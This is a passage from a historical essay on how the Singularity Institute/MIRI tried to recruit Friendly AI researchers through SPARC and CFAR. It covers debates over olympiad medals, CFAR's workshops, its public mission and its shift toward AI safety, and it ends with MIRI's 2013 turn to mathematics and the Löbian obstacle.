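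Some of the criteria may also conflict. A commenter who was probably Wei Dai (he links to Dai's essays as his own) argued that a highly rational person would be unsure about morality, so might not count as "altruistic". He thought such a person would probably conclude that AI risk was the best thing to work on, but would be ready to change their mind. If the institute had to choose, he preferred the more rational candidate to the more altruistic one. He also worried that a team with one philosophical thinker and many mathematicians would have nobody to catch the philosopher's mistakes.

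Secrecy was another problem. If six people each have a 95% chance of keeping a dangerous secret, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That explains why Muehlhauser put trustworthiness so high on the list. It also supports a commenter's view that anyone relying on even six researchers to keep a secret perfectly should not be trying to build a Friendly AI. Another reader saw no harm in losing people to Google, since a former colleague there might warn the institute if Google did something dangerous.

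Muehlhauser did not assume that the institute should host such a team, but he argued that working towards one was useful anyway because it would make the institute more effective and attract capable people to the cause. reup disagreed because he thought other AI developers would ignore safety warnings from a competitor and a small organisation should not divide its attention. He imagined a donor asking who was on the team, and the institute answering that it was training high school students because it could find no researchers it trusted, that the leader had written excellent Harry Potter fan fiction, and that the results were secret. Although each part of the plan has a reasonable defence, the donor would hear them all together.

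### How rare the right people would be

Muehlhauser gave no numbers for how many mathematicians would meet the other five criteria. If, for illustration, one in five met each criterion and the criteria were independent, one in 3,125 would meet all five. A critic estimated that IMO medals would yield fewer than 500 candidates a year. At 500 a year, the institute could expect to find one qualified person about every six years, and would need about 56 years to find the nine people Yudkowsky had pictured in a basement.

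The result changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share who qualify | Average wait for one person |
|---|---|---|
| One in five meets each criterion, independently | 1 in 3,125 | 6 years |
| Training raises commitment and rationality to one in two | 1 in 500 | 1 year |
| Everyone who is committed is also trustworthy | 1 in 625 | 15 months |
| One in five meets the first criterion, and half of those remaining meet each further one | 1 in 80 | 2 months |
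| Only one in 1,000 is deeply committed to reducing AI risk | 1 in 625,000 | 1,250 years |

The third row follows a commenter's suggestion that trustworthiness is part of commitment. The fourth assumes that good qualities tend to go together, as they might if conscientious people are usually both hard-working and reliable. Having one quality can also make another less likely. If committed people were only half as likely as others to be unusually rational, as Dai's argument might suggest, people with all the qualities in the first row would be half as common as it shows, at one in 6,250.

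The last row is probably the most realistic for 2012, when very few mathematicians had heard of AI risk. If one person in five is already rational enough, perfect rationality training can multiply the number of recruits by five at most, while raising commitment from one in 1,000 to one in 20 would multiply it by 50. So in Muehlhauser's scheme, rationality training helps mainly if it also persuades people about AI. Yudkowsky's theory in 2009 was that it would, which Karnofsky doubted.

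The institute could also have relaxed the first criterion. A young mathematician suggested in the comments that it might be much easier to accept mathematicians of more average ability who met the other criteria. In his experience, a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many others who can understand and develop them. If ten times as many people passed a lower mathematical bar, every wait in the table would be a tenth as long. Whether these people would be useful, however, depends on the question about geniuses and helpers that readers had debated in 2008.

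### Are olympiad medals a good filter?

One reader, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad, asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" He had nearly missed the first round because he procrastinated, and looking back he found the questions quite easy. He argued that plenty of able people never enter and that winning a medal is no evidence of character. The two teammates he had kept track of were studying medicine "to make money". He suggested a wider search, perhaps among the top 1% in a university entrance exam.

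Muehlhauser answered that he had written about the medal-winning *level*, and IMO results were only one sign of it. Dai suggested that the institute's enthusiasm had something to do with Paul Christiano, a research associate who had won a silver medal. Someone from the institute denied this, saying they had been "IMO fetishists" before they met him.

Christiano evidently wrote the next defence of medals, since its author discusses his own medal and his influence on the institute. He admitted that most people at the required level of ability have no medal and that some medallists are below it, but he thought contests produce far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. He said he would have missed his own medal had things gone slightly differently. His other reason for favouring contestants was that they form a community that SPARC's instructors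 knew and had credibility with, and he thought it could benefit from exposure to rationality.

Muehlhauser asked for better predictors of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam, and a perfect score at a young age on the math section of the SAT, the American university entrance test. Somebody answered, "Past achievement in original math research, of course." A later reader pointed out that few teenagers have done any original research. Those who have done some usually worked on a problem that an adviser chose carefully and guided them through, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is theirs.

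reup raised the question of background. He thought that a contestant almost always needs at least a middle-class family and a relative or teacher who spots the talent, and that a growing number have pushy parents and regular tutoring. Both of the IMO medallists he had known at university had gone through early tutoring programmes and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. He considered such "hothouse personalities" among the riskier people to put on a Friendly AI team. Another commenter replied that many top scorers train alone or with local friends, and that websites had made this easier.

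Readers also disagreed about how much competition the institute would face. A silver medallist from the previous year had noticed no rush of companies, and a gold medallist said his medal had brought him no offers in 20 years. But a silver medallist from the informatics olympiad said companies, mostly finance firms and technology start-ups, had approached him steadily throughout his four years at university. If these three anecdotes are typical, the institute had a better chance with young mathematicians than with young programmers.

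Later research supports Christiano on the value of medals. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched 37,244 participants in five science olympiads against the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, as had roughly one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university examined. Of the top 100 scorers in the 2000 mathematics olympiad, 65% had gone on to earn a doctorate.

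In the same study, IMO participants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, so about seven in eight went to people the filter would miss because they had never taken part. Some of those winners were at school when the olympiads were much smaller, so the proportion may change. Missing most of the talent would matter little for a team of nine if enough medallists were willing to join. But if hardly anyone is willing, as Muehlhauser believed, overlooking a committed person without a medal would be a serious loss. The prizes also measure research, so a recruiter could not use them to judge the other five criteria.

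Self-doubt could shrink the pool further. One commenter observed that many people who do well in the Putnam attribute it to luck, so a request for successful contestants to get in touch would miss some of them. He wanted the institute to collect the names of everyone interested and judge their ability for itself. Another reader suggested that it publish problems that were safe to share but typical of the field, then invite the people who did best on them to work on the dangerous ones. This would have tested applicants on the actual work, but the institute would first have had to write down some problems.

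### SPARC's first session and what followed

MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) called SPARC "a major step forward" in finding young mathematicians who might be useful for the institute's research. In June, Muehlhauser added that the programme would have no classes on existential risk but would draw young talent "toward efficient altruism in general". SPARC therefore covered the first of his five steps in 2012, and only half of the second.

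One reader doubted that SPARC was needed. Established summer programmes such as Ross and PROMYS already taught gifted students, with better funding and long experience, and the institute could approach their graduates a few years later. The institute replied that those programmes did not teach what SPARC taught "and they don't put these young students into contact with us". It also asked him how he would measure whether SPARC was more effective, and he wasn't sure. Another reader compared the calendars of seven rival programmes and found that SPARC would overlap with the last days of three. The organisers had filled their places for top students anyway, by posting invitations directly to many of the people they wanted.

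The institute and CFAR jointly sponsored the first session, which ran from 6 to 13 August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, and was free for students. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Christiano, one of the main organisers, reported that it had drawn "many of the very best high school mathematicians". About half of the teaching covered rationality in the style of Less Wrong, and the other half covered the mathematics of probability. He wrote that students were enthusiastic and that the session went about as well as CFAR's other programmes. He expected it to help CFAR learn "how to reach a wider audience". Within five months, SPARC's backers had presented it both as a way to find researchers and as practice for teaching the public.

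Critch, another instructor, described the teaching in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*. Students learned mathematical tools for large decisions, such as comparing public policies or charities, and practised noticing biases in choices such as which career to pursue. They also worked on productivity and on getting along with people, to prepare them to work in teams on "important problems", which he did not specify.

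One student's account suggests that the practical lessons made the deepest impression. Evan Chen, who attended in 2013 and 2014 and was a counsellor in 2015, wrote in *Things SPARC* that about a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from the programme. He learned to tell 90% confidence from 70%, to guard his time aggressively, and to drop activities that added little to his life. There were classes on posture, and he practised leaving his comfort zone by climbing trees. He also thought that the other students mattered more than people realise, because it is very hard to become good at reflection on one's own. AI is not on his list. SPARC seems to have worked well for him as rationality training, so his account is better evidence for the second step of the plan than for the third.

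The organisers became more explicit about AI within a few years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, funded Jacob Steinhardt's application for $88,050. In the application, which the institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023) reproduces, Steinhardt proposed to help students choose a career with a large positive impact, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Two classes would deal specifically with the effects of AI on society.

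*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists more than ten SPARC classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey that the instructors discussed effective altruism with students but did not push them into it. According to Davey, they did not push students towards AI either. The official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, including medicine and law. This was broader than Muehlhauser's aim, although the programme now taught more about AI than it had when the institute was openly looking for recruits. According to Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, by 2026 the programme had AI safety classes taught by people who had worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organisations that train people for the field.

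Open Philanthropy recommended $304,000 for SPARC in 2016, in the hope that students would become more aware of effective altruism and AI risk. It thought highly of the instructors and had no doubt that the students were unusually talented, but found the programme's impact hard to assess because it was young and its students were still in high school. It also paid $120,000 for a pilot of a European version, as it noted in its grant to CFAR that year. It recommended a further $700,000 over two years (*Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022*) and made a final "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024 (*SPARC — General Support*).

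The early results were modest if the purpose was to find Friendly AI researchers. In 2018, when most of the first students would have been in their early twenties, Davey's examples of alumni projects were a company that made spreadsheets for finance and a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. He added that SPARC had inspired a European programme explicitly focused on AI risk. Zhang compared the groups that alumni were forming to "a bunch of little sparks" and did not know what they would become.

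Even so, the programme would have needed only a few successes to justify its cost. It spent about $90,000 in 2015, or about $2,600 to $3,000 per student if it had the 30 to 35 students that Davey gives as usual. If one student in 25 became a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, each such researcher would have cost $64,000 to $75,000, less than the institute had been paying Yudkowsky a year. These figures understate the cost, because four of the five main people running SPARC worked on it without pay. At least two of them, Christiano and Steinhardt, were doctoral students in computer science, and so were already the kind of people the programme was meant to find.

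## The Center for Applied Rationality: public mission and actual audience

SPARC taught a few dozen gifted teenagers a year. Adults who wanted similar training could go to CFAR, which took over this work from the Singularity Institute in 2012. Many of CFAR's supporters believed it existed to raise the sanity waterline, and its early publicity gave them good reason to. By 2020 about 1,900 people had attended one of its longer programmes.

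Salamon worked on CFAR from the start, initially at Yudkowsky's suggestion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who joined the early discussions, later recalled that the group went ahead despite the large opportunity cost and great uncertainty about whether the project would succeed. In CFAR's founding principles, Salamon wrote that she hoped to create a community of people who were good at getting things done, formed accurate beliefs even from limited data, and wanted to make the world better. The last of these is a motive rather than a reasoning skill, and an organisation that hoped its students would go on to work on AI risk would have far more reason to ask for it than a school for the general public.

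### What CFAR told the public

CFAR's early website began with decisions everyone makes about health, family and work. CFAR said that people of all levels of education and intelligence make the same kinds of mistakes without noticing, even when they think carefully. It would turn research on these mistakes into mental exercises, to "bring the fruits of experimental psychology to bear for individuals and the world". It would teach adults and "exceptional youth", and add to what was known about teaching the subject at universities. It also claimed to be building a community of "tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers and others.

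The website described a problem that everyone has but offered to help a narrower group. An appeal for donations, for example, described giving tools to "aspiring young rationalists", whose better decisions would benefit society. A careful reader might have concluded that CFAR meant to train a few people and benefit the world indirectly through them.

Many supporters read it differently. In 2013 Ben Pace, then 16, wrote that if CFAR discovered reliable training methods and published them, it could massively raise the waterline "on a global scale". A donor who gave $100 to the 2015 fundraiser wrote, "Let's raise that sanity waterline!"

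Pace's version would explain why an organisation with such a large aim might run small workshops. CFAR would use them to test its methods, and the public would benefit once the results came out. This depends on the methods working without an instructor. CFAR eventually put its handbook online for free, and one reader who had never attended a workshop (he found them "far too culty") called it the best self-help manual he had ever read. He used several of its techniques regularly, though he said nothing in it had changed his life. An extra reader of a free handbook costs almost nothing, so even modest benefits could add up if enough people read it.

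### Small workshops at $3,900 a head

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more from 2012 to 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Its standard workshop cost $3,900, six times what the institute had asked for a three-day camp in spring 2012. Participants usually stayed together in a large house, took small classes, practised in pairs and talked late into the evening.

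Several of the classes taught simple procedures:

- In "goal factoring", a participant lists the aims behind something he does and looks for a better way to achieve each one.
- "Inner simulator" asks him to picture a plan in detail and notice what he actually expects to happen, which may differ from what he says he expects.
- In "double crux", two people who disagree look for the beliefs that their disagreement depends on, and check whether either has evidence that would interest the other.
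- "Focused grit" means trying to solve a problem for five minutes by the clock before calling it impossible.

None of this requires unusual mathematical ability, but the format limited how many people CFAR could teach. It had about 1,900 guests in nine years, or roughly 210 a year. At that rate, it would take 95 years to teach 20,000 people, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" could reasonably mean, and over 4,700 years to teach a million. The website's figure would be more plausible if it included people who learned from participants. If each guest had taught ten others, the total would be about 21,000. CFAR did favour applicants who seemed likely to teach others well and offered them more financial aid, but it would have had to survey participants to find out how many people they taught.

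In *What's going on at CFAR?*, which she wrote for a fundraiser in the winter of 2025–26, Salamon says she used to most value guests who might do good work on AI safety, which to her meant mathematical or programming ability and a style of thinking like MIRI's. She also valued people who might donate, organise other alumni or visibly spread the community's culture. She now regrets having been too tired and frightened about AI to take much interest in skills that she and her colleagues lacked.

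CFAR was open with some supporters about being selective. One who heard it present its plans at a 2014 effective altruism conference recalled it saying that it could teach only a limited number of people. It therefore looked for people with some combination of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped they would pick up the qualities they lacked from one another.

Fees could have covered part of the cost. CFAR would have taken in about $7.4 million, or $820,000 a year, if all 1,900 guests had paid the full price, but the true figure must be lower because of the financial aid. Effective altruists supplied a significant part of the workshop revenue, and people worried about AI supplied a large majority of the donations. According to Salamon, these donors gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way, so they apparently understood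 CFAR's purpose better than the man who gave $100 to raise the waterline.

### Randomised admissions and the problem of measuring rationality

CFAR said publicly that it was following up its participants in trials with randomised admissions, in which an organisation decides which applicants are acceptable and then admits some of them at random. This would have corrected the main flaw in the study of the 2011 Minicamp, whose participants were the applicants Salamon most wanted.

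The difficulty, as with the Minicamp, is the number of participants. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That means 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. A short course might well have an effect of 0.2 on income or happiness, but to detect it, CFAR would have had to fill 16 workshops of 25 people by random selection.

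It had enough guests for that over nine years. But it would also have had to keep 400 acceptable applicants out for a year, losing or postponing up to $1.56 million in fees unless the workshops were oversubscribed. A lottery also conflicts with choosing guests for their usefulness, since an organisation that has found a promising AI researcher will not want to leave the researcher's admission to chance.

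In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) frankly describes how CFAR decided what to teach. CFAR kept a class if the staff found it convincing, if students liked it and seemed to change, and if the staff liked the changes, both straight away and at follow-ups months or years later. The process Salamon describes involved no randomised trials. The follow-ups make it better evidence than an exit survey, but people often sign up for self-improvement when their lives are going badly, and many of them would have been happier a year later even without the classes.

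Salamon wished that CFAR had checked more often whether its techniques helped people make lasting progress on difficult work outside the workshop. She thought it hadn't because such checks are slow and their results unpredictable, while a class that students enjoy is rewarding immediately. Many participants' goals were also poor tests of the techniques. Someone who wants a better career or more confidence in public speaking can feel he is making progress by learning to persuade himself or others, even if he understands the world no better.

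One commenter pointed out a further problem, which is that two biases can cancel each other out. People tend to underestimate how much work a project will take, and they also give too little weight to rewards in the distant future. Suppose that a project will eventually be worth 100 to somebody and will cost 60 in effort, so that it is worth doing. He values the distant reward at only 40, but he also expects the effort to cost only 35, so he goes ahead. If a workshop then teaches him to estimate the effort correctly, he will compare 40 with 60 and give up. A test of his forecasts would show that the workshop had succeeded, although his decision had become worse. (The commenter thought CFAR had struck a reasonable balance and that most people benefited.)

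Former participants gave very different estimates of the benefits. One wrote that the workshops had permanently increased her sense of agency, though she did not expect the same for most people. A lawyer who had attended a 2011 minicamp thought that ideas about rationality could help awkward young engineers build a social life and become 10% to 20% more productive. That would be a good return on $3,900 for anyone with an engineer's salary, but he had hoped for much more, including "rationalist tycoons, rationalist Olympians, rationalist professors, rationalist mayors, rationalist DJs".

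### The case for focusing on AI safety

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (3 December 2016), Salamon announced that CFAR now had AI safety as its explicit aim. CFAR would try to improve the thinking of "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She named three groups: AI researchers and graduate students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

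She argued that making AI safe is an unsolved research problem, so nobody has opinions worth copying on a large scale. She thought that better thinking among the people working on AI safety would help more than a larger number of people who said they supported it. CFAR should therefore, in her view, teach general skills to the people whose mistakes would matter most. She asked her readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them.

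Yudkowsky's 2009 argument depended on some unknown share of new rationalists taking an interest in AI. The new approach removed this weakness because CFAR could start with people who were already interested, and it would not matter if good reasoners in general preferred other causes. But CFAR still had to show that its training made these people better at research.

Salamon called the strategy "Brier-boosting", after the Brier score for probability forecasts, to distinguish it from "signal-boosting", or spreading one's own opinions. In the comments, Jonah Sinick observed that good forecasters have low Brier scores, so boosting them would be wrong. He also thought the score treated small probabilities badly. He imagined four people who had given different probabilities to an event that then happened. The table adds the logarithmic score he preferred, −log₂ of the probability the forecaster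 gave to what happened. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 19.9 |

The gap between 50% and 40% is bigger under the Brier score than the gap between 1% and one in a million. This hardly matters for most everyday forecasts. But people who disagree about whether to work on a possible catastrophe may be disagreeing about whether its probability is 1% or one in a million, and a 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort, much more than a one-in-a-million chance would.

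Another reader asked whether people who know a lot about AI are likely to lack rationality. Someone answered with a story that Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped discover the planning fallacy, tells about a mistake of his own. Kahneman was part of a team writing a textbook on judgement, and its members guessed they would finish in about two years. He then asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

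The story shows that brilliant researchers make elementary mistakes, which supports Salamon's choice of audience. But it also shows that knowing all about a mistake may not stop someone from making it. One reader remarked that if CFAR could reliably cure the planning fallacy, it was wasting its time on AI safety when it could make a fortune from the software industry.

CFAR kept its general workshops. Salamon expected to spend about as much time developing them as before, partly because she valued an independent community of rationalists and CFAR still needed the fees. Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, she promised to give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if it might lead them to what CFAR considered the wrong conclusion. She judged a teaching method by whether it would still work if students knew the reasoning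 behind it. But she would not promise to serve every cause equally, because CFAR was too small to do so.

Salamon disliked simple descriptions of the change. On a discussion page by Zolayvar (2016), which described CFAR's mission as partly focused on AI safety, she asked for a "wrong question button". She offered an alternative, "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not worked out how to put it clearly. Comments on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* suggest that outsiders also found the mission unclear. Several commenters found the statement full of jargon. Another asked for evidence that the people CFAR trained were unusually well placed to help the world, compared with other equally intelligent people in rich countries.

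### The fear that the cause would shape the methods

The lawyer from the 2011 minicamp made the most detailed objection. He agreed that AI risk was a very important cause and was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers. But he worried that staff who regarded AI as the most important problem, and who spent nearly all their time with people who agreed, would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that view. Students would then get the best of the tools that encouraged people to work on AI risk, which might not be the best tools available. CFAR might also miss techniques that only people with a different kind of mind would think of.

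He thought that AI was a particularly bad cause for this purpose because nobody could easily measure progress on it, whereas both experts and laymen can check the average temperature to track global warming. If CFAR trained the leading experts on AI risk and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, few of them would be able to tell CFAR that it was failing. He believed that about half of CFAR's efforts already went to AI. He expected that devoting all of them to AI would increase AI risk, because the loss of outside ideas would outweigh the extra seminars. He decided he would probably stop his modest annual donations.

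One reader of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* expected participants to feel more pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A recent participant who was sceptical of MIRI's work had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be". Some critics may have thought the change was more drastic than it was, and at least one person had misread the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety".

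A defender replied that the lawyer had counted seminars but overlooked the value of coordination. If the members of a group all know that the others are committed to AI safety, each can make plans that rely on the rest. A publicly neutral organisation cannot offer that assurance. Defenders also pointed to two alumni, Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had attended workshops before they helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with Elon Musk, who then pledged $10 million to AI safety.

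That is probably the best evidence that CFAR had an effect on AI risk, but it is hard to know how much credit CFAR deserves. Tallinn was already donating to the Singularity Institute before CFAR existed, so the workshops did not win him over to the cause. They may have helped more by introducing people to one another than by improving their reasoning, in which case a good conference might have done the same.

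### What Salamon later said about the methods

The lawyer's prediction proved fairly accurate. By 2019 CFAR was running workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and its *May Newsletter* that year welcomed the use of some material developed there in the general workshops. In *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote that the AI workshops of 2018 to 2020 were partly a recruiting aid for MIRI. Much of MIRI's research was secret, so she wanted participants to judge MIRI's ability by the thinking they saw in the room. She therefore chose some classes to make the staff look competent, and avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often kept quiet when her own opinion differed from MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong.

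Salamon's main example is a technique called "internal double crux", in which a person sets up a conversation between the part of himself that believes an argument and the part that doesn't feel it is true. She had noticed that mathematicians do something similar when they have checked a proof but do not yet see why the theorem must hold. Participants spent about 90 minutes applying the technique to AI risk. Salamon meant it to improve their reasoning, but she featured it prominently in the AI workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

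Salamon came to suspect that the technique often let people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out while working on AI safety. After a session with her he was no longer very worried about this, went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later. She had several similar stories. A participant replied that the technique had taught him the opposite, to listen to feelings he could not put into words. Salamon described her whole account as personal guesswork, and a few stories on either side cannot show what usually happened.

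Working on AI sometimes improved the teaching, as Salamon had hoped. She found some of the programmes for MIRI's researchers fruitful, and a method for noticing vague discomfort with an idea became more respected at CFAR because it had helped with real research. The trouble therefore came more from the kind of feedback CFAR got while pursuing its cause than from having one. CFAR could see within days whether a workshop had made people more interested in AI safety, but it might wait years to learn whether the workshop had made them better at working on it.

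AI safety had also influenced CFAR's teaching long before 2016. The first minicamps in 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of the institute, included a class or two on the subject. CFAR then dropped it from the official programme, but AI remained one of Salamon's main motives. It affected whom she admitted, and she wanted to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. One reader doubted this, because a short story about postage stamps had convinced him years earlier, when he knew nothing of Bayes. The bias that critics expected the 2016 change to create therefore already existed, and the announcement made it public.

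### The dispute over what CFAR had been trying to do

In the discussion of *Comment reply*, somebody wrote that CFAR had been too strange and too fond of jargon to succeed in its mission of bringing rationality to the masses. Salamon answered that this had never been much of its mission, and that from its founding CFAR had been more interested in fairly small groups who might greatly benefit the world. She regretted not having chosen a better name and written clearer fundraising posts. She did not think the confusion was an accident, because people gave CFAR money and praise when it sounded as though it would "do all the things".

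By September 2025 a critic had compared this answer with the text of the early website. He predicted that many, possibly most, people who knew about CFAR would have said it was trying to raise the sanity waterline of the whole population. If it was not, he thought its public statements were too misleading to be accidental.

Salamon largely accepted the charge. She called the statements "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". The staff had many conflicting visions for CFAR and avoided contradicting anyone who hoped it would pursue a particular one. When they wrote to donors, they asked "what can we say that'll sound good and be true", rather than what they were prepared to commit to. She agreed that "tens of thousands" did not match the number of people who came to workshops.

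Salamon also corrected her earlier account of the group's history. At first they had thought about reaching hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it) that an untrained person could read aloud to a local group. They had even imagined persuading the kind of donors who support art museums to fund work that would help the public think more clearly about legislation. She said they had mostly moved on from these ideas by the time of the 2012 minicamps. She had few good ideas for reaching the public and thought she knew how to run a good camp. She also liked charging the people she taught, because CFAR would then be responsible to them. She admitted that this was ironic, since donors who cared about AI were paying for much of the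 work.

This recollection came more than a decade later, but it fits the workshops' prices and size. The idea of reaching a broad audience may have lasted a little longer than she remembered. In September 2012 Christiano still expected the first session of SPARC to help CFAR learn how to do so. CFAR also collaborated on a rationality class at Berkeley, and Galef began her popular book, *The Scout Mindset*, while she worked there. Salamon guessed that Galef, who left after a few years, had cared more than the others about the public.

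At least one former colleague rejected the description of CFAR's publicity. He wrote that he had worked unusually hard to be honest when speaking for the organisation, and he doubted the charge was fair to most of what his colleagues had written, including nearly all of Salamon's own statements. A former employee who worked there from 2017 to 2021 remembered repeated attempts to settle what CFAR was for, which failed because the staff could not agree. Several of them really were trying to raise the sanity waterline, each in their own way.

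These accounts conflict less than they seem to. CFAR's staff could all have described their hopes honestly, and the public could still have formed a false idea of how CFAR would spend its money. The main disagreement is about blame. Nobody in the discussion identified a large programme that CFAR had run for the general public.

Part of the disagreement was over what "raising the sanity waterline" meant. Salamon took it to mean something that happens to millions of people, and she said CFAR had mostly not attempted that. But she thought it "basically true" that CFAR had tried to raise the waterline of intelligent hobbyists who could pay for a workshop and were willing to practise. She wrote that she and some colleagues had combined this with trying to attract people unusually likely to help the world, and with trying to influence what those people did. She now believed that they had drawn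 people into ways of finding meaning that made them easier to control, though she would not have put it that way at the time.

CFAR could have reached more people more cheaply. A professor who commented on *Comment reply* wished that CFAR had produced a "course in a box", with handouts, exams and exercises that any interested lecturer could use. If 100 lecturers had each taught it to 25 students a year, it would have reached 2,500 people annually, about 12 times as many as the workshops. Another reader thought expanding this way might have been better even for finding exceptional people. The best ten of 10,000 trainees could easily be better than ten people CFAR picked in advance, unless CFAR was very good at recognising talent.

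### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

CFAR stopped running its regular workshops after 2020. A reply in *How is it going with CFAR*, an undated exchange probably from about that time, describes the organisation as "on sabbatical" and considering online workshops or helping other groups. CFAR held some experimental workshops in Prague in 2022. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a short programme at a summer camp, the first thing resembling a workshop that CFAR had offered for some time.

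In September 2025 Salamon announced two full pilot workshops and asked people to call the organisation "*A* Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the only official centre for the subject. The first pilot took place in California that November. It was CFAR's first regular workshop since 2022, according to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*. The second followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

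The audience was still small, with room for about 25 participants at each workshop. They paid between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on age and income, with people under 25 paying the least. As in the past, participants could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth the money. Salamon advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, because there was some evidence that workshops of this kind could trigger an episode. A programme for the general public would need less risky methods or some way of screening participants.

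About two thirds of the material came from the old workshops. Much of the rest aimed to help participants understand and develop their own ways of thinking instead of adapting to someone else's plan. All the instructors now worked very part-time. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that people who teach rationality should also do something difficult outside teaching, and Salamon admitted she had not believed him when he recommended part-time work.

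Salamon thought the new workshops had solved the problem that troubled her most, the staff's habit of treating guests as people to influence. She reported in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she had felt relaxed in November, that the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys, and that participants particularly liked a long session in which they took turns helping with one another's projects. These signs are encouraging, but they are the same kind of evidence the institute had collected in 2011.

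Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, commented on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He thought that more than 95% of past participants had come to no harm, but that some staff members had agendas, often undisclosed, that they could put ahead of participants' interests. He did not trust them to have changed. Sabien gave no specific incidents, and another commenter complained that this left nobody able to answer him. His general point, however, is close to what Salamon had written about herself in 2022.

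CFAR had no proven way to pay for itself in its new form. A workshop with 25 participants would bring in $125,000 if everyone paid full price and $50,000 if everyone paid the lowest price. Salamon hoped fees would roughly cover costs, but was also asking for donations that winter. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* announced another workshop of the same length, with a similar mix of old and new classes.

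## Mathematical workshops and the dispute over whom to recruit, 2013

By early 2013 CFAR was teaching rationality and Singularity University owned the Summit, so the renamed MIRI had to decide what it would still do itself. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it announced in April that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013).

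MIRI doubted that more outreach would do much good. Two more prestigious allies, the Future of Humanity Institute and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were also beginning to explain AI risk to the public. MIRI did not claim that the public had become saner or that public sanity no longer mattered.

### From programmers to mathematicians

MIRI classed an open problem in Friendly AI as mathematics if someone could state it clearly, and as philosophy if nobody yet could. It chose the mathematics problems partly because a mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a well-stated one, and might work on it without caring about AI at all. Research on how AI might develop, by contrast, required unusual knowledge and several assumptions that most academics did not share. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, was delighted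 that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on MIRI's first mathematical result within hours.

The ideal recruit had changed a good deal since the wiki page that asked for Java programmers. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, admitted that he had once assumed Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem. He now advised people to study mathematics and theoretical computer science. A colleague explained in the comments that most of the work would be turning vague questions into mathematical ones and solving them, and that clever programming might come later.

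### The result that started the workshops

MIRI had already tried the new approach in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, a colleague of Herreshoff's at Google, met for a week (MIRI, 2013). They worked on a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Roughly, a mathematical system can prove that a weaker system is reliable, but not that it is reliable itself. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code only if it can prove that the new version will reason reliably. In the most obvious design, each new version then has to rely on a weaker mathematical system than the last, so the AI can prove less after each rewrite. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that an AI could make a million changes to itself and provably stay benevolent.

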